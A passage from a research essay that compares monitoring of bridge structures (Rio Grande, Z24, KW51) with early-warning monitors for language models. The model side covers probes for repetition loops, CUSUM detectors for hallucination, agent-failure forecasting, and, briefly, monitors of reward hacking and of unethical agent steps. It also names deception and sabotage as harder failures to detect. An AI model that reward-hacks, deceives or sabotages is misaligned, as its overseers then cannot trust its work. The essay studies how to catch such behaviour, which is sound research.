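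Wilhelm and colleagues describe these scores as an early signal, but they did not show that the signal comes before the hack. They did not mark the token at which any hack began, so the lead time cannot be measured. One would also expect high scores at the start of a response from a classifier trained to recognise which copy is writing. Such a classifier could give high scores to every response from the copy trained on hacks, including honest ones.

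Averaging can also hide a failure that starts late in the text. Suppose a model writes 400 honest tokens that score 0.1 each and then 100 hacking tokens that score 0.9 each. The average is 0.26, so the monitor raises no alarm, even though the token scores rose sharply where the hacking began. For a direct answer, the average isn't complete until the user has the whole text. When the model reasons first, the monitor could classify the reasoning before the final answer, but it would then be making the same kind of forecast as Chan and colleagues' probe, with no measured lead within the reasoning.

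### Marking the onset and fixing the threshold

To measure early warning, researchers need to know where each failure begins and to choose a threshold before the test. De Negri and colleagues built PREWARN, an evaluation protocol based on these two requirements, and applied it to repetition loops in three open models: Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

The researchers first had to find the onset of each loop. Every loop in their data ran until the model reached its limit of 4,096 tokens, so they needed to examine only the responses that hit the limit. Claude Sonnet 5 read each of these and quoted the text where the loop began. It also had to separate loops from useful repetition, such as a search that tries one number after another. Human reviewers then checked every such response in the test sets. They confirmed at least 97% of the loops on each model but moved the onset in 8% to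 26% of them.

Without those corrections, an alarm raised after a loop had begun could have counted as early. On Apertus, Claude had placed 10 of 139 onsets between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late.

De Negri and colleagues then trained linear probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. They set each threshold on validation data so that at most 5% of healthy responses raised a false alarm. A single token above the threshold was enough to count a healthy response as a false alarm. On the test data, they compared the position of the first alarm in each looping response with the onset of the loop.

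The protocol does not require a limit on false alarms. For harmful content, where missing a failure may be worse than raising a false alarm, an operator could instead limit the share of failures the monitor misses.

### Warnings of repetition loops

The main test contained 116 loops from Apertus, 284 from Llama and 315 from Mistral. The simplest probes, which De Negri and colleagues call "frozen", read the model's activations without changing the model. They raised an alarm at some point in at least 99% of the loops, but the timing varied greatly between models. In the table, each percentage is the share of alarmed loops in which the first alarm came before the onset. The number in brackets is the median lead time in tokens, which is negative when the typical alarm came after the onset.

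| Monitor | What it reads | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | activations | 66% (172) | 59% (137) | 26% (−108) |
| Share of repeated phrases | text | 30% (−148) | 36% (−231) | 20% (−192) |
| Share of repeated tokens | text | 27% (−230) | 36% (−262) | 20% (−301) |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | model's output probabilities | 11% (−536) | 12% (−964) | 8% (−496) |
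| Token-limit rule | length | 0% (−3,276) | 0% (−2,958) | 0% (−3,688) |
| Random alarms | nothing | 25% (−985) | 34% (−632) | 17% (−1,254) |

The frozen probes gave early warning of most loops on Apertus and Llama, but on Mistral they mostly detected loops that had already started. Their false-alarm rates on the test data were between 5.2% and 5.6%, close to the budgeted rate.

At 50 tokens a second, a lead of 137 tokens lasts less than three seconds, which is short for a person but enough for a program to stop the response or try again from an earlier point. In terms of the P-F interval, the time needed to act is almost zero, so whether an alarm comes before the onset matters much more than how early it comes. De Negri and colleagues did not test whether stopping or steering the model at that moment prevents the loop.

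For looping, a late alarm is nearly as useful as an early one. The token-limit rule fires on the last token, so we can work out where the loops begin from its lead times. On Mistral, the median loop began about 408 tokens into the response and ran for another 3,688. An alarm 108 tokens into such a loop would prevent 97% of the wasted output. The repeated-phrase rule, which typically fired after 192 tokens, would prevent about 95% without access to activations. A late alarm would be much less useful for a failure that does its damage at once, such as deleting a file.

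The results also depend heavily on the false-alarm budget. With a budget of 10%, the frozen probes gave early warning in 75% of the loops where they raised an alarm on Apertus, 72% on Llama and 38% on Mistral. With a budget of 1%, the figures fell to 43%, 18% and 8%, and the median alarm came after the onset on all three models. The median alarm on Apertus and Llama therefore comes before the onset only if the operator accepts fairly frequent false alarms. A stricter threshold misses the weak signals before the onset, so the alarm is raised only by the strong ones inside the loop.

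### Why AUROC hid the difference

AUROC did not reflect these differences. The frozen probes scored 0.999 on Apertus and Llama and 0.992 on Mistral, where most alarms were late. The token-limit rule did about as well. It gives a score of 1 to the last token of any response that reaches the limit and 0 to everything else, so it can never warn of a loop before the loop has used up all the available tokens.

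Its high AUROC follows from simple arithmetic. Every looping response reaches the limit, so every one gets a score of 1. Nearly all healthy responses end sooner and get 0. On Apertus, about 0.2% of healthy responses also reached the limit and tied with the loops. A tie counts as half a correct ranking, so

AUROC ≈ 1 − 0.002 / 2 = 0.999

On Llama and Mistral, this rule had the highest AUROC of all the monitors, so anyone choosing by AUROC would have picked a monitor that never gives early warning. Accuracy is just as misleading. Loops made up only 3.2% of the Apertus test responses, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right 96.8% of the time.

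De Negri and colleagues confirmed the problem by rearranging the scores of three probes on Apertus. AUROC depends only on the highest score in each response, so they kept that score and moved the others. When they shuffled the scores at random within each response, the first alarm came before the onset in 95% to 96% of alarmed loops. When they kept only the highest score, this fell to 1% or 2%. The AUROC was the same in both cases. (They used a 1% false-alarm budget for this test.)

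AUROC was also a poor way to choose between probes. Across 27 ways of training a probe, the ranking by AUROC was consistent from validation to test data, but it agreed only weakly with the ranking by warning coverage. Warning coverage is the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that a probe flags. At one layer, the probe with the best AUROC flagged less than a third as many of those tokens as another probe whose AUROC was 0.0003 lower.

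De Negri and colleagues cite a similar result from hospitals, an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before clinicians had ordered the first relevant test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model appears to have relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

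### Comparison with random alarms and text rules

De Negri and colleagues produced the random alarms by flagging each token with a small fixed probability, chosen to use the same 5% budget. The first random alarm is about equally likely to fall anywhere in a response, so the share of early alarms is higher when loops begin later. That share was higher on Llama, where the median loop began about 1,140 tokens in, than on Mistral, where loops began earlier. Mistral's earlier loops may also partly explain its probe's poor result, because the probe had less text in which to give a warning.

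At the 5% budget, the frozen probes beat random alarms on all three models. At 1%, they did so only on Apertus. On Llama, 18% of the probe's first alarms were early, compared with 32% of the random ones. But the probe caught 97% of the Llama loops, while random alarms caught only 7%, so the probe gave early warning of about 18% of all loops and random alarms about 2%. The probe was still the better monitor, although most of its alarms came after a loop had begun.

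None of the text rules did much better than random at the 5% budget. This is expected of the repetition rules, because the text repeats only after the first cycle of a loop is complete. The model's confidence also rises only once it starts copying that cycle. With a 10% budget, the gap narrowed on Llama, where both repetition rules gave early warning of just over half the loops they flagged, compared with 72% for the probe and 37% for random alarms.

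This comparison doesn't show that activations are necessary for early warning. De Negri and colleagues trained their probes on hundreds of labelled loops, whereas the text rules were fixed formulas with only a few settings. The model computes its activations from the text, so a text classifier trained on the same loops could in principle learn the same warning signs. The test didn't include such a classifier, so some of the probes' advantage may come from the training rather than the activations.

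The probes may also have used length as a clue. On Apertus and Llama, the typical loop began after most healthy responses had ended, so a response that got that far was more likely to loop. De Negri and colleagues acknowledge this. A useful comparison would be a rule that raises an alarm at a fixed token count, chosen so that only 5% of healthy responses run longer. The token-limit rule raises its alarm only at the end, so it can't show how much of the probes' lead a simple counter would match.

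There is some evidence of a more specific signal. On Apertus and Llama, the frozen probes flagged the last 256 tokens before the onset about three times as often as earlier tokens. But tokens close to the onset also come later in the response, so length could also explain part of this rise. On Mistral, the flagging rate did not rise before the onset.

De Negri and colleagues also used LoRA to adjust the layers below the probe, so that the probe reads a modified copy of the model. On Apertus, this raised warning coverage from 19% to 52%, but the share of alarmed loops with an early first alarm rose only from 66% to 70%. Many of the extra flags came long before the onset, often in responses that the simpler probe had already flagged. The modified copy also has to process the text separately, so this monitor takes more computation.

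The study covers only one type of failure, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the frozen probes warned less often on kinds of prompts absent from training. A response that looped and then stopped by itself counted as healthy, which may have inflated the false-alarm rates. Repetition is also unusually easy to label. Nobody can mark the first token of a deceptive plan with the same confidence, and without a reliable onset, researchers can't tell whether a signal came before the failure or after it began.

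### Detecting the moment of change

The probes above score each token separately. Another approach, long used in factories to detect when a process starts to go wrong, is to accumulate weak evidence over time. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied this approach to hallucinations, passages in which a model makes claims that its source material doesn't support.

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each token x provides evidence equal to the logarithm of how much more likely it is under failure than under normal operation. The monitor adds this to a running total and never lets the total fall below zero:

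S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln[p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)])

Here p₁ is the probability of the token's measured features during a failure, and p₀ is their probability in normal text. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the last two normal tokens contribute −0.5 and 0.2, taking S to 0 and then 0.2. If the first four tokens of a hallucination contribute 1.0, 0.6, −0.3 and 1.2, S rises to 1.2 and 1.8, dips to 1.5 and reaches 2.7, so the alarm sounds at the fourth token. No single token was enough to trigger it. Resetting S at zero prevents a long stretch of normal text from hiding a later failure.

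The theory also gives a lower limit on the average delay. If false alarms come on average once every γ tokens, and each failing token provides D units of evidence on average, then for large γ

delay ≥ ln γ / D

Itkin estimated D at about 3.5 for a set of 33 features that included text statistics and the model's output probabilities but no activations. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit is 4.6 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

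Real detectors were much slower. Itkin tested them on 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained a hallucination. The best ones, built on a small network that carries information from token to token, took 11 to 13 tokens to react to the hallucinations they caught, while a linear detector took 31. Hallucinated passages in this collection averaged about 11 tokens, so an average one would be nearly over when even the best detectors raised an alarm.

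Those delays exclude the hallucinations that the detectors missed. The best detectors caught under a third of the onsets, and when Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The detectors missed this many even with a false-alarm limit that was lenient by the standard De Negri and colleagues used. If false alarms occurred independently at a rate of one per 100 tokens, about 70% of healthy 120-token responses would contain at least one. Itkin notes that limiting false alarms to 1% of such responses would require a per-token rate about 120 times lower.

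Accumulating evidence across tokens helped less than improving the score for each token. Replacing the linear score with a better one shortened the delay by about 13 tokens, and adding the running total saved another four or five. Itkin calculated that the learned score used less than a quarter of the evidence in the features. Neither retuning it nor adding features based on generating the response several times helped much. He suggests activations as one possible source of better evidence but did not test them.

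CUSUM can warn of a failure only if something measurable changes before the failure begins. In Itkin's model, the features change when the failure begins, so even a perfect detector would react a little late. Early warning also requires a detection delay shorter than the time between the internal change and the failure, which corresponds to the P-F interval of a bearing.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in reasoning models. Before these models began repeating sentences word for word, they often repeated the same ideas in different words, starting many sentences with "But" or "Wait". Their activations settled into a recurring pattern during this phase, and Duan and colleagues used CUSUM to detect it. According to De Negri and colleagues, this method gave early warning of 64% to 76% of loops, with lead times of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens.

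Those lead times are about ten times as long as the ones for Apertus and Llama, but the two studies measured different things. Duan and colleagues accepted false alarms on 24% to 34% of healthy cases, roughly five to seven times the 5% limit. They also defined onset as the start of the repeated text. If repeating the same ideas already counts as failure, some of their early alarms detected a failure that had already begun.

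### Forecasting agent failures from text alone

Language-model agents carry out tasks such as searching a website or fixing a program over many steps, which can leave more time to intervene. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *PrefixGuard* that a monitor can forecast failures in such tasks without reading activations. They used about 62,000 recorded runs from four collections of tasks, covering web browsing, customer service, specialised skills and command-line work.

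Huang and colleagues' monitor turns the record of each step, including the action, the tool and the result, into a list of weighted word counts. A small recurrent network then updates its estimate of the risk of failure. The training labels showed only whether each run eventually succeeded, so nobody had to mark individual mistakes. The team set the alarm threshold so that no more than 10% of successful runs would trigger it.

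When trained to predict failure at any later point, the monitor gave an alarm before the end in 66% to 88% of failed runs. On average, 40% to 62% of the run remained at the alarm, counting missed failures as zero. For a typical 37-step command-line task, 62% is about 23 steps. The monitor gave false alarms in 9% to 11% of successful runs. A version trained to predict failure within three steps gave much less advance warning, though it caught nearly every failure on two of the four collections.

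One simpler method raised an alarm in every failed run in three of the collections, but only when 4% to 8% of the run was left. De Negri and colleagues found the same gap between detection and early warning in repetition loops. A large language model asked to judge the risk without training for the task did no better than the simpler method at ranking risky moments. Together with the trained monitor's good results, this suggests that text can carry useful warning signs but that a monitor needs examples to learn them.

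Huang and colleagues measured lead time from the end of the run, not from the mistake that caused the failure. In one example, an agent was trying to restore a customer's picture messaging, and the monitor first raised an alarm at step 13 of 20, seven steps before the final verdict. If the agent had already made the decisive mistake, the alarm detected a failure already under way, though stopping there could still have saved the remaining steps. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the monitor may have partly learned which tasks are hard. Huang and colleagues have not measured how well it works on new tasks or new agents.

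*PreAct-Bench* (2026) deals with the timing problem by cutting each record just before the agent's first openly unethical step. A monitor has to predict from the earlier steps whether the agent will misbehave, so any correct prediction comes before that step. But the benchmark scores monitors by F1, without a limit on false alarms, so its results don't show how many warnings an operator would get at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

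Setting such a limit for agents also takes many complete tasks, because the steps within one task are not independent. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a monitor of web agents reached an AUROC of 0.874 and raised no false alarms on 23 healthy calibration cases. That was too few cases even for a 10% limit, which requires 29 by the same calculation that gives 59 for a 5% limit. The study therefore left the monitor switched off instead of reporting a false-alarm rate of zero.

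## Comparisons of sensor position on structures and of layer and token in models

The monitors described so far read each system at chosen positions, and other positions might have given different results. In 1993, researchers were able to test this on an interstate highway bridge over the Rio Grande in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The bridge was due for demolition, so they could cut into one of its girders in stages and check after each cut whether their sensors located the damage.

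### Four cuts in a girder

The deck rested on two steel girders about 3 metres deep. The researchers cut the north girder near the middle of its central span, which was about 49 metres long. *Damage Detection Algorithms Applied to Experimental and Numerical Modal Data* (Farrar and Jauregui, 1996) describes four stages of cutting. The researchers first cut a two-foot (61-centimetre) slit halfway up the web, the girder's vertical plate. Next, they extended the slit to the bottom of the web. They then cut halfway through the bottom flange, the horizontal plate along the girder's lower edge, and finally severed it. This left only the top four feet of the web and the top flange to carry the load at that point.

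Before the first cut and after each one, a hydraulic shaker on the deck pushed the bridge with a random force, and the team recorded the response with two sets of accelerometers. One set had 26, spread over both girders and all three spans of the section they tested, with only three between the supports of the damaged span on the north girder. The other had 11, all on that span and about 16 feet (5 metres) apart. (Cawley puts the second set at 16, but the original reports give 11.)

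The resonance frequencies were of little use. The lowest started at 2.48 hertz and rose to 2.52 after the first cut, although a cut cannot make a girder stiffer. It was 2.46 after the third cut and fell clearly only after the fourth, to 2.30.

Farrar and Jauregui therefore compared five methods that use mode shapes. A mode shape is the pattern in which a structure bends when it vibrates at one of its resonance frequencies, and each accelerometer measures that pattern at one point. Damage shows up best in the curvature of the shape, because

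curvature = M / (E × I)

where M is the bending moment, E the stiffness of the steel, and I a measure of how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. A cut lowers I, so the girder bends more sharply there. The first slit lowered I by only 0.15%. To find the curvature, the methods draw a smooth curve through the measured points, and a curve through points 12 metres apart can easily miss a slight kink between them.

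With the 26 sensors and six modes, the methods located the damage reliably only after the fourth cut. With the 11 sensors, the damage index method located all four cuts, and a method based directly on curvature located the last two and narrowed the first two down to two or three places. The damage index method also falsely indicated damage at several places with the 26 sensors, but at none with the 11.

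Part of what the closer sensors achieved could also be achieved with the distant ones by discarding uninformative modes. When the damage index method used only the first two modes, it located all four cuts with the 26 distant sensors too. The additional modes had made the result worse because some of them had a node near the cut, a point that hardly moves as the structure vibrates, and so they barely responded to the damage. The third mode, for example, had a frequency of 3.50 hertz before any cutting and 3.49 after the flange was gone.

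Closer sensors didn't help every method either. A method that estimates changes in stiffness located all four cuts from the 26 sensors with two modes, but only the last cut from the 11. Jauregui and Farrar (1996), in *Comparison of Damage Identification Algorithms on Experimental Modal Data from a Bridge*, suggest this is because the method needs mode shapes scaled by mass. That scaling requires a record of the shaker's force, which the team used only with the 26 sensors, so the two sets differed in more than position. The researchers also knew where the cuts would be when they placed the 11 sensors, whereas the owner of an ordinary bridge wouldn't know where damage would occur.

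### Local and global sensing

A strain gauge is a local sensor. A crack disturbs the strain in the surrounding steel over a distance comparable to the crack's length, so a gauge one metre from a 5-centimetre crack reads almost the same as it would on an undamaged girder. A normal reading is therefore good evidence about the steel next to the gauge but almost none about the rest. If each gauge covered 10 centimetres of a 128-metre girder, a single row would need 1,280 gauges, and a crack above or below the row could still go unnoticed. Farrar and colleagues point out that most instruments for ordinary inspection are also local, so an inspector has to decide in advance where to look.

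A resonance frequency is a property of the whole structure, so one accelerometer can measure it from any point that moves in that mode of vibration. This measurement has the weaknesses that caused the monitoring of oil platforms to fail.

Cawley describes a trade-off between the area each sensor covers and its sensitivity to damage. He recommends local sensors for following a crack that an inspection has already found, or for watching places known to be vulnerable. In his view, the test with 11 sensors on the Rio Grande bridge gave useful results by departing from the original aim of judging a whole structure from a few points. At the same spacing, the tested section would have needed about 50 sensors, and the whole eastbound bridge, with three such sections, about 150. Scanning lasers and video cameras may make such dense measurement cheaper, since they can measure vibration at many points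 without attached sensors.

### Effective independence

Engineers usually have to choose sensor positions before any damage exists, and the choice matters most where they cannot correct it later. Kammer and Triller (1992) contrast ground tests, where a structure can be "literally plastered" with sensors that are easy to move, with tests in orbit, where weight and cost limit the number of sensors and moving them may be impossible.

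The standard method, which Kammer introduced in 1991, is called effective independence. It looks for positions from which an engineer can best tell the modes apart. Suppose a structure vibrates in two modes, with strengths q₁ and q₂. A sensor at a position where the mode shapes have the values (a, b) measures a × q₁ + b × q₂, plus some noise. If Φ is the matrix with one row of mode-shape values per sensor, the method seeks the positions that maximise

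det(ΦᵀΦ)

When the noise is independent and equally strong at every sensor, a larger determinant means less uncertainty about q₁ and q₂. For two sensors with values (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is simply (ad − bc)². Take three candidate positions with the values (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.1), and money for two sensors:

| Positions chosen | Determinant |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7) | 0.49 |
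| (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1) | 0.01 |
| (0.7, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.1) | 0 |

The best pair combines a sensor that responds only to the first mode with one that responds strongly to both. If the sensor at (0.1, 0.1) replaced the second sensor, an engineer could still separate the modes in principle, but noise would hide the weak signal. The last pair cannot separate the modes because both sensors respond to them in the same proportion. They measure only the sum q₁ + q₂, so averaging more readings would not help.

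Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Barthorpe and Worden (2020), in *Emerging Trends in Optimal Structural Health Monitoring System Design*, calculate that there are 1.95 million ways to choose six positions from 36 on an aircraft wing, and about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose six from 1,000. Kammer's method instead starts with all the candidates and repeatedly removes the one that contributes least. The contributions are the diagonal entries of the matrix

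E = Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ

In the example, all three positions have a determinant of 0.5, and their contributions are 1, 0.98 and 0.02. Removing a position multiplies the determinant by one minus its contribution. The method therefore removes the third position, which leaves a pair with a determinant of 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, the highest of any pair in the table.

Barthorpe and Worden note that the method doesn't penalise positions with a weak signal, so it can do badly in noisy conditions. The method dropped the weak position in this example only because a stronger one provided the same information. If a position with the values (0, 0.1) were the only candidate that responded to the second mode, its contribution would be 1, and the method would keep it however noisy its signal was.

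Effective independence also optimises sensor positions for measuring modes, not for finding damage. Newer methods choose sensors by how well a classifier can tell damaged from undamaged states. According to Barthorpe and Worden, few studies have tested complete monitoring designs in experiments.

Engineers can usually calculate a structure's mode shapes from a computer model before damage occurs. They can also use the model to find where monitoring will be weak. Farrar and Jauregui simulated cuts at other places along the central span. Four of the five methods missed a cut that went through the lower web but left the flange intact. It was 40 feet from a support, where the bridge's own weight causes little bending. An engineer can find such places from the drawings and put local sensors there.

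### Comparing layers

Position in a language model means the layer and token at which a probe reads, together with the pooling rule that turns many token scores into one decision. Researchers have often fixed the layer in advance. De Negri and colleagues reviewed repetition detectors and found some that read only the final layer and one that combined all layers. Work by Skean and colleagues suggests, however, that simple probes often read features best in the middle of a network.

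De Negri and colleagues instead trained probes at every layer except the first in each of their three models. On Apertus, the layer made little difference to the frozen probes' AUROC, which stayed above 0.96, or to their best accuracy, which varied by less than 3%. But warning coverage, the share of the last 256 tokens before a loop that the probe flags, was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. It was 19% at layer 15, the layer they selected.

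In the bridge test also, all five methods located the severed flange from either set of sensors, so only the smaller cuts showed which combinations of sensors and method were better. Similarly, a loop that is already under way is easy to detect at any layer, and the layers differ mainly in how well a probe can detect the weak signs that precede it. Researchers who compare positions using only fully developed failures may wrongly conclude that position is unimportant.

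Choosing the layer by warning coverage requires labelled failures, but the choice seems to carry over to new data of the same kind. De Negri and colleagues ranked their 27 ways of training a probe, each at its own selected layer, by warning coverage on validation data and again on test data. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.94, so they put about 97% of pairs of training methods in the same order.

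The best layer was less stable across models. Apertus, Llama and Mistral all have 32 layers, but for the frozen probes the selection rule gave layer 15 on Apertus and Llama and layer 5 on Mistral. For the adapted probes, which also adjust the layers below them, it gave layer 30 on Apertus, 6 on Llama and 11 on Mistral. Even on Apertus alone, three runs of one training method that differed only in random seed gave layers between 5 and 16. The method that De Negri and colleagues finally adopted gave layer 15 every time.

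The Mistral result may not identify a good layer. The frozen probe at layer 5 detected no sign of an approaching loop. Even if no layer contains an early signal, one will have the highest score, and reporting only that layer may make its score look meaningful.

These results concern one kind of failure, loops, in models of similar size. Deception or sabotage could be easiest to detect at quite different layers, and the loop results are not evidence against this.

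### Comparing tokens and pooling rules

The choice of training tokens also matters. De Negri and colleagues trained some probes on a 512-token window around the onset of the loop and labelled only the loop as positive. On test data, these probes flagged 11% of the last 256 tokens before a loop, and 54% of their first alarms came early. When they also labelled the 256 tokens before the onset as positive, the figures rose to 19% and 66%, while the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.9987 to 0.9994. Relabelling existing data can therefore make a probe better at warning of a failure, as long as the researcher knows where each failure begins.

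The same score can also mean different things at different points in a response. In healthy responses, all the probes flagged more tokens as the text grew longer. A single threshold for all positions will therefore produce more false alarms in long answers. A monitor of generated text might need to correct for length, much as bridge engineers correct for temperature and Nghiem and colleagues corrected for the number of training steps.

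On Apertus, response length does not seem to fully explain the signal. The adapted probes flagged a larger share of tokens long before a loop than at any of the first 2,048 positions in healthy responses. De Negri and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe can predict well in advance that a response will go wrong. On Llama, healthy responses reached the same level if they ran long enough, so length may explain more of the signal there.

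A pooling rule then determines which scores count. Alarms usually use the highest score in the response, so a single spike can trigger them. Suppose a healthy response has one token that scores 0.9 and scores 0.1 everywhere else, while a failing response has four consecutive tokens at 0.7. The highest-score rule ranks the healthy response as more dangerous. If the monitor instead requires four consecutive tokens above a threshold of 0.5, it flags only the failing response, but the alarm comes three tokens later than if one token above 0.5 were enough.

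De Negri and colleagues tried this rule on three probes at layer 15 of Apertus, with a false-alarm limit of 1%. They recalibrated the threshold, which can be lower when isolated spikes no longer count. Warning coverage rose for all three probes, from 2.8% to 8.0%, from 1.8% to 5.2% and from 22% to 30%. But the share of first alarms that came before the loop began stayed at 24% and 43% for two probes and fell from 24% to 20% for the third. With the rule, the monitor flagged more of the text before a loop but did not give early warning of more loops.

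### How far the comparison with sensors holds

The clearest difference is that reading another layer of a model requires no new hardware, unlike adding a sensor to a structure. A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, so probes on all 32 layers would take about 260,000. An 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 16 billion operations to produce each token. Copying and storing the activations takes additional time and memory, but simple probes can still cover every layer with very little overhead.

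After a failure, researchers who kept the text and the model's weights can also run the text through the model again and read a layer that nobody was monitoring at the time. Engineers investigating a collapsed bridge cannot get readings from a gauge they never installed. In this respect, a language model is the opposite extreme from Kammer and Triller's space structures.

The distinction between local and global sensing doesn't apply well to models. A strain gauge responds only to the steel beside it, but information from earlier layers and tokens accumulates in the residual stream, so a single activation can reflect the whole text so far. This may be why activations at every layer of Apertus distinguished looping responses from healthy ones. A probe still cannot detect anything that the model computes only after the layer being probed.

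Because information accumulates in this way, neighbouring layers probably give overlapping readings. Barthorpe and Worden describe a family of sensor placement methods that minimise the information each sensor shares with the others. A researcher could similarly choose the layers whose scores overlap least. However, a layer's score can overlap little with the others because it is mostly noise, so selecting useful layers requires knowing how the failure affects each one.

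Bridge engineers can often calculate that effect. They know the load, the stiffness of the steel and where bending is greatest, so they can simulate a crack that has never occurred and see which sensors would respond. Nobody has a comparable model that predicts at which layer or token a new kind of misbehaviour will appear. De Negri and colleagues had to find the right layer by experiment, using 567 labelled loops to train the Apertus probes and 108 to choose among them. Developers who want warning of a failure they have never seen have no such examples to help them choose a layer, even though they can read all of them.

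Even if a monitor reads all the layers, someone must still decide how to combine them. There are about 900,000 ways to choose six layers from 32, and with only 108 failures to judge by, some poor combinations will look excellent by luck. Even real extra measurements can obscure a signal. In the Rio Grande test, six modes located the small cuts less well than two. Extra layers can also add false alarms. If any one of several probes can trigger the monitor, and each flags the full 5% of healthy responses allowed, the combined rate will exceed 5% unless they all flag the same ones. The operator then has to raise the thresholds, and a layer with a weak but real early signal may no longer trigger an alarm in time.

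## Tests under changed conditions and on changed systems

A monitor's threshold is based on readings taken under particular conditions. When those conditions change, the readings can change even if nothing has failed. A well-known example is the Z24, a concrete highway bridge in Switzerland.

### A year of readings from the Z24 bridge

The Z24 bridge dated from 1963 and had a main span of 30 metres. According to *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge*, it had no known structural problems, but it was demolished at the end of 1998 because a new railway beside the road required a bridge with a longer side span. Before the demolition, researchers monitored the bridge for almost a year and then damaged it in stages. They carried out fifteen damage tests and measured the bridge's vibration during the night after each one.

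The air temperature that year ranged from −9°C to 36°C. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) puts the effect on the bridge's natural frequencies at about 30% for temperature and about 7% for the damage. An engineer would therefore learn little about damage from the size of a frequency change alone. Temperature changes the stiffness of the material, and frozen soil also changes how firmly the ground holds the bridge, as *One year monitoring of the Z24 bridge* points out.

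Peeters and De Roeck (2001) used the healthy readings to model each frequency as a function of temperature. If a later reading falls outside the model's confidence interval, something other than temperature has probably changed it. The simplest such model is a straight line:

expected frequency = a + b × temperature

residual = measured frequency − expected frequency

In the invented example below, the healthy readings give a = 4.00 hertz and b = −0.005 hertz per degree. The readings scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.01 hertz, and the alarm limit is three standard deviations, or 0.03 hertz. Damage lowers the frequency by 0.08 hertz.

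| Temperature | Condition | Measured (Hz) | Expected (Hz) | Residual (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35°C | healthy | 3.830 | 3.825 | +0.005 |
| 5°C | healthy | 3.970 | 3.975 | −0.005 |
| 5°C | damaged | 3.895 | 3.975 | −0.080 |
| −8°C | healthy | 4.300 | 4.040 | +0.260 |
| −8°C | damaged | 4.220 | 4.040 | +0.180 |

The damaged bridge at 5°C has a higher frequency than the healthy bridge at 35°C, so no threshold on the raw frequency could separate them, but the residual does so easily.

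### What the correction leaves out

The last two rows show what happens when the line no longer fits. The Z24's frequencies rose during very cold weather, probably because the deck stiffened, according to *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022). A straight line fitted to warmer days misses this. In the example, an alarm for any large residual would go off on every freezing day, whether or not the bridge was damaged, while an alarm only for low residuals would miss the damage until the thaw. Engineers can fit a curve or treat frost as a separate condition, but only if they have readings from the undamaged bridge in freezing weather. That is one reason to monitor for at least a year before relying on the alarms.

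Measuring temperature at one point is also not enough. *On topological data analysis for structural dynamics* (2022) lists humidity and soil temperature as further influences on the Z24 bridge. Farrar and colleagues show that another bridge's first mode shape was skewed differently at 10 a.m. and 5:30 p.m. because the sun had heated opposite sides.

Correcting each measurement's average for the weather may not be enough. *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) found that temperature and humidity also changed the correlations between 14 natural frequencies of the KW51, a steel railway bridge near Leuven in Belgium. Suppose one frequency is one standard deviation above its expected value and another is one below. If the two normally rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9, this is very unusual. The usual measure of squared distance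 from normal is 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, and a 1% false-alarm limit would be about 9. If the correlation drops to zero in some weather, the distance is only 2, well within the limit. A monitor that corrects only the averages would still use the 0.9 correlation and raise a false alarm.

The correction also needs complete data. *Covariate-Adjusted Functional Data Analysis for Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) had frequency records for 200 days on the KW51, but only 129 covered all 24 hours, and the temperature and humidity records also had gaps. It therefore also tried a version that uses only the frequencies.

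Another option is to choose a feature that temperature hardly affects. *Investigating the influence of damage and frost on the strain mode shapes* describes a steel railway bridge with 80 fibre-optic strain sensors. Temperature can completely mask the effect of severe damage on a bridge's natural frequencies, but it can have almost no effect on the pattern of strain along the bridge. Measuring that pattern requires a dense row of sensors.

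### Borrowing damage data from other bridges

Temperature correction needs only readings from an undamaged structure, so it doesn't address the shortage of labelled damage data. Farrar and colleagues propose addressing that shortage with population-based monitoring, which uses labelled data from one structure to interpret readings from a similar one.

The first step is to decide which structures are similar enough. Farrar and colleagues describe each bridge as a graph, with its main components as points and the connections between them as lines. They then find the largest part that two graphs share and convert its size into a score from 0 to 1. In a test on eight real bridges, the two beam-and-slab bridges scored high with each other, as did the two truss bridges and the two suspension bridges. All other pairs scored low.

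The second step is to make the readings comparable. A simple method is to express each reading as a number of standard deviations from that bridge's healthy average. Suppose a frequency of the first bridge has a healthy average of 4.00 hertz and a standard deviation of 0.02, and a known crack lowered it to 3.90, a drop of five standard deviations. On a second bridge with a healthy average of 2.50 hertz and a standard deviation of 0.01, a reading of 2.45 is also five standard deviations low, so it would suggest similar damage. This works only if the same kind of damage has a similar effect on both bridges.

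Data borrowed from another structure can make a monitor worse, which researchers call negative transfer. Hughes, Poole and colleagues (2023), in *A decision framework for selecting information-transfer strategies in population-based SHM*, point out that the harm depends on which mistake the monitor makes. Confusing a cold healthy bridge with a warm healthy one may do no harm, but confusing a healthy bridge with a damaged one leads to a needless repair or a missed one. They propose estimating how much the borrowed data would improve the owner's decisions, and borrowing only if the gain exceeds the cost.

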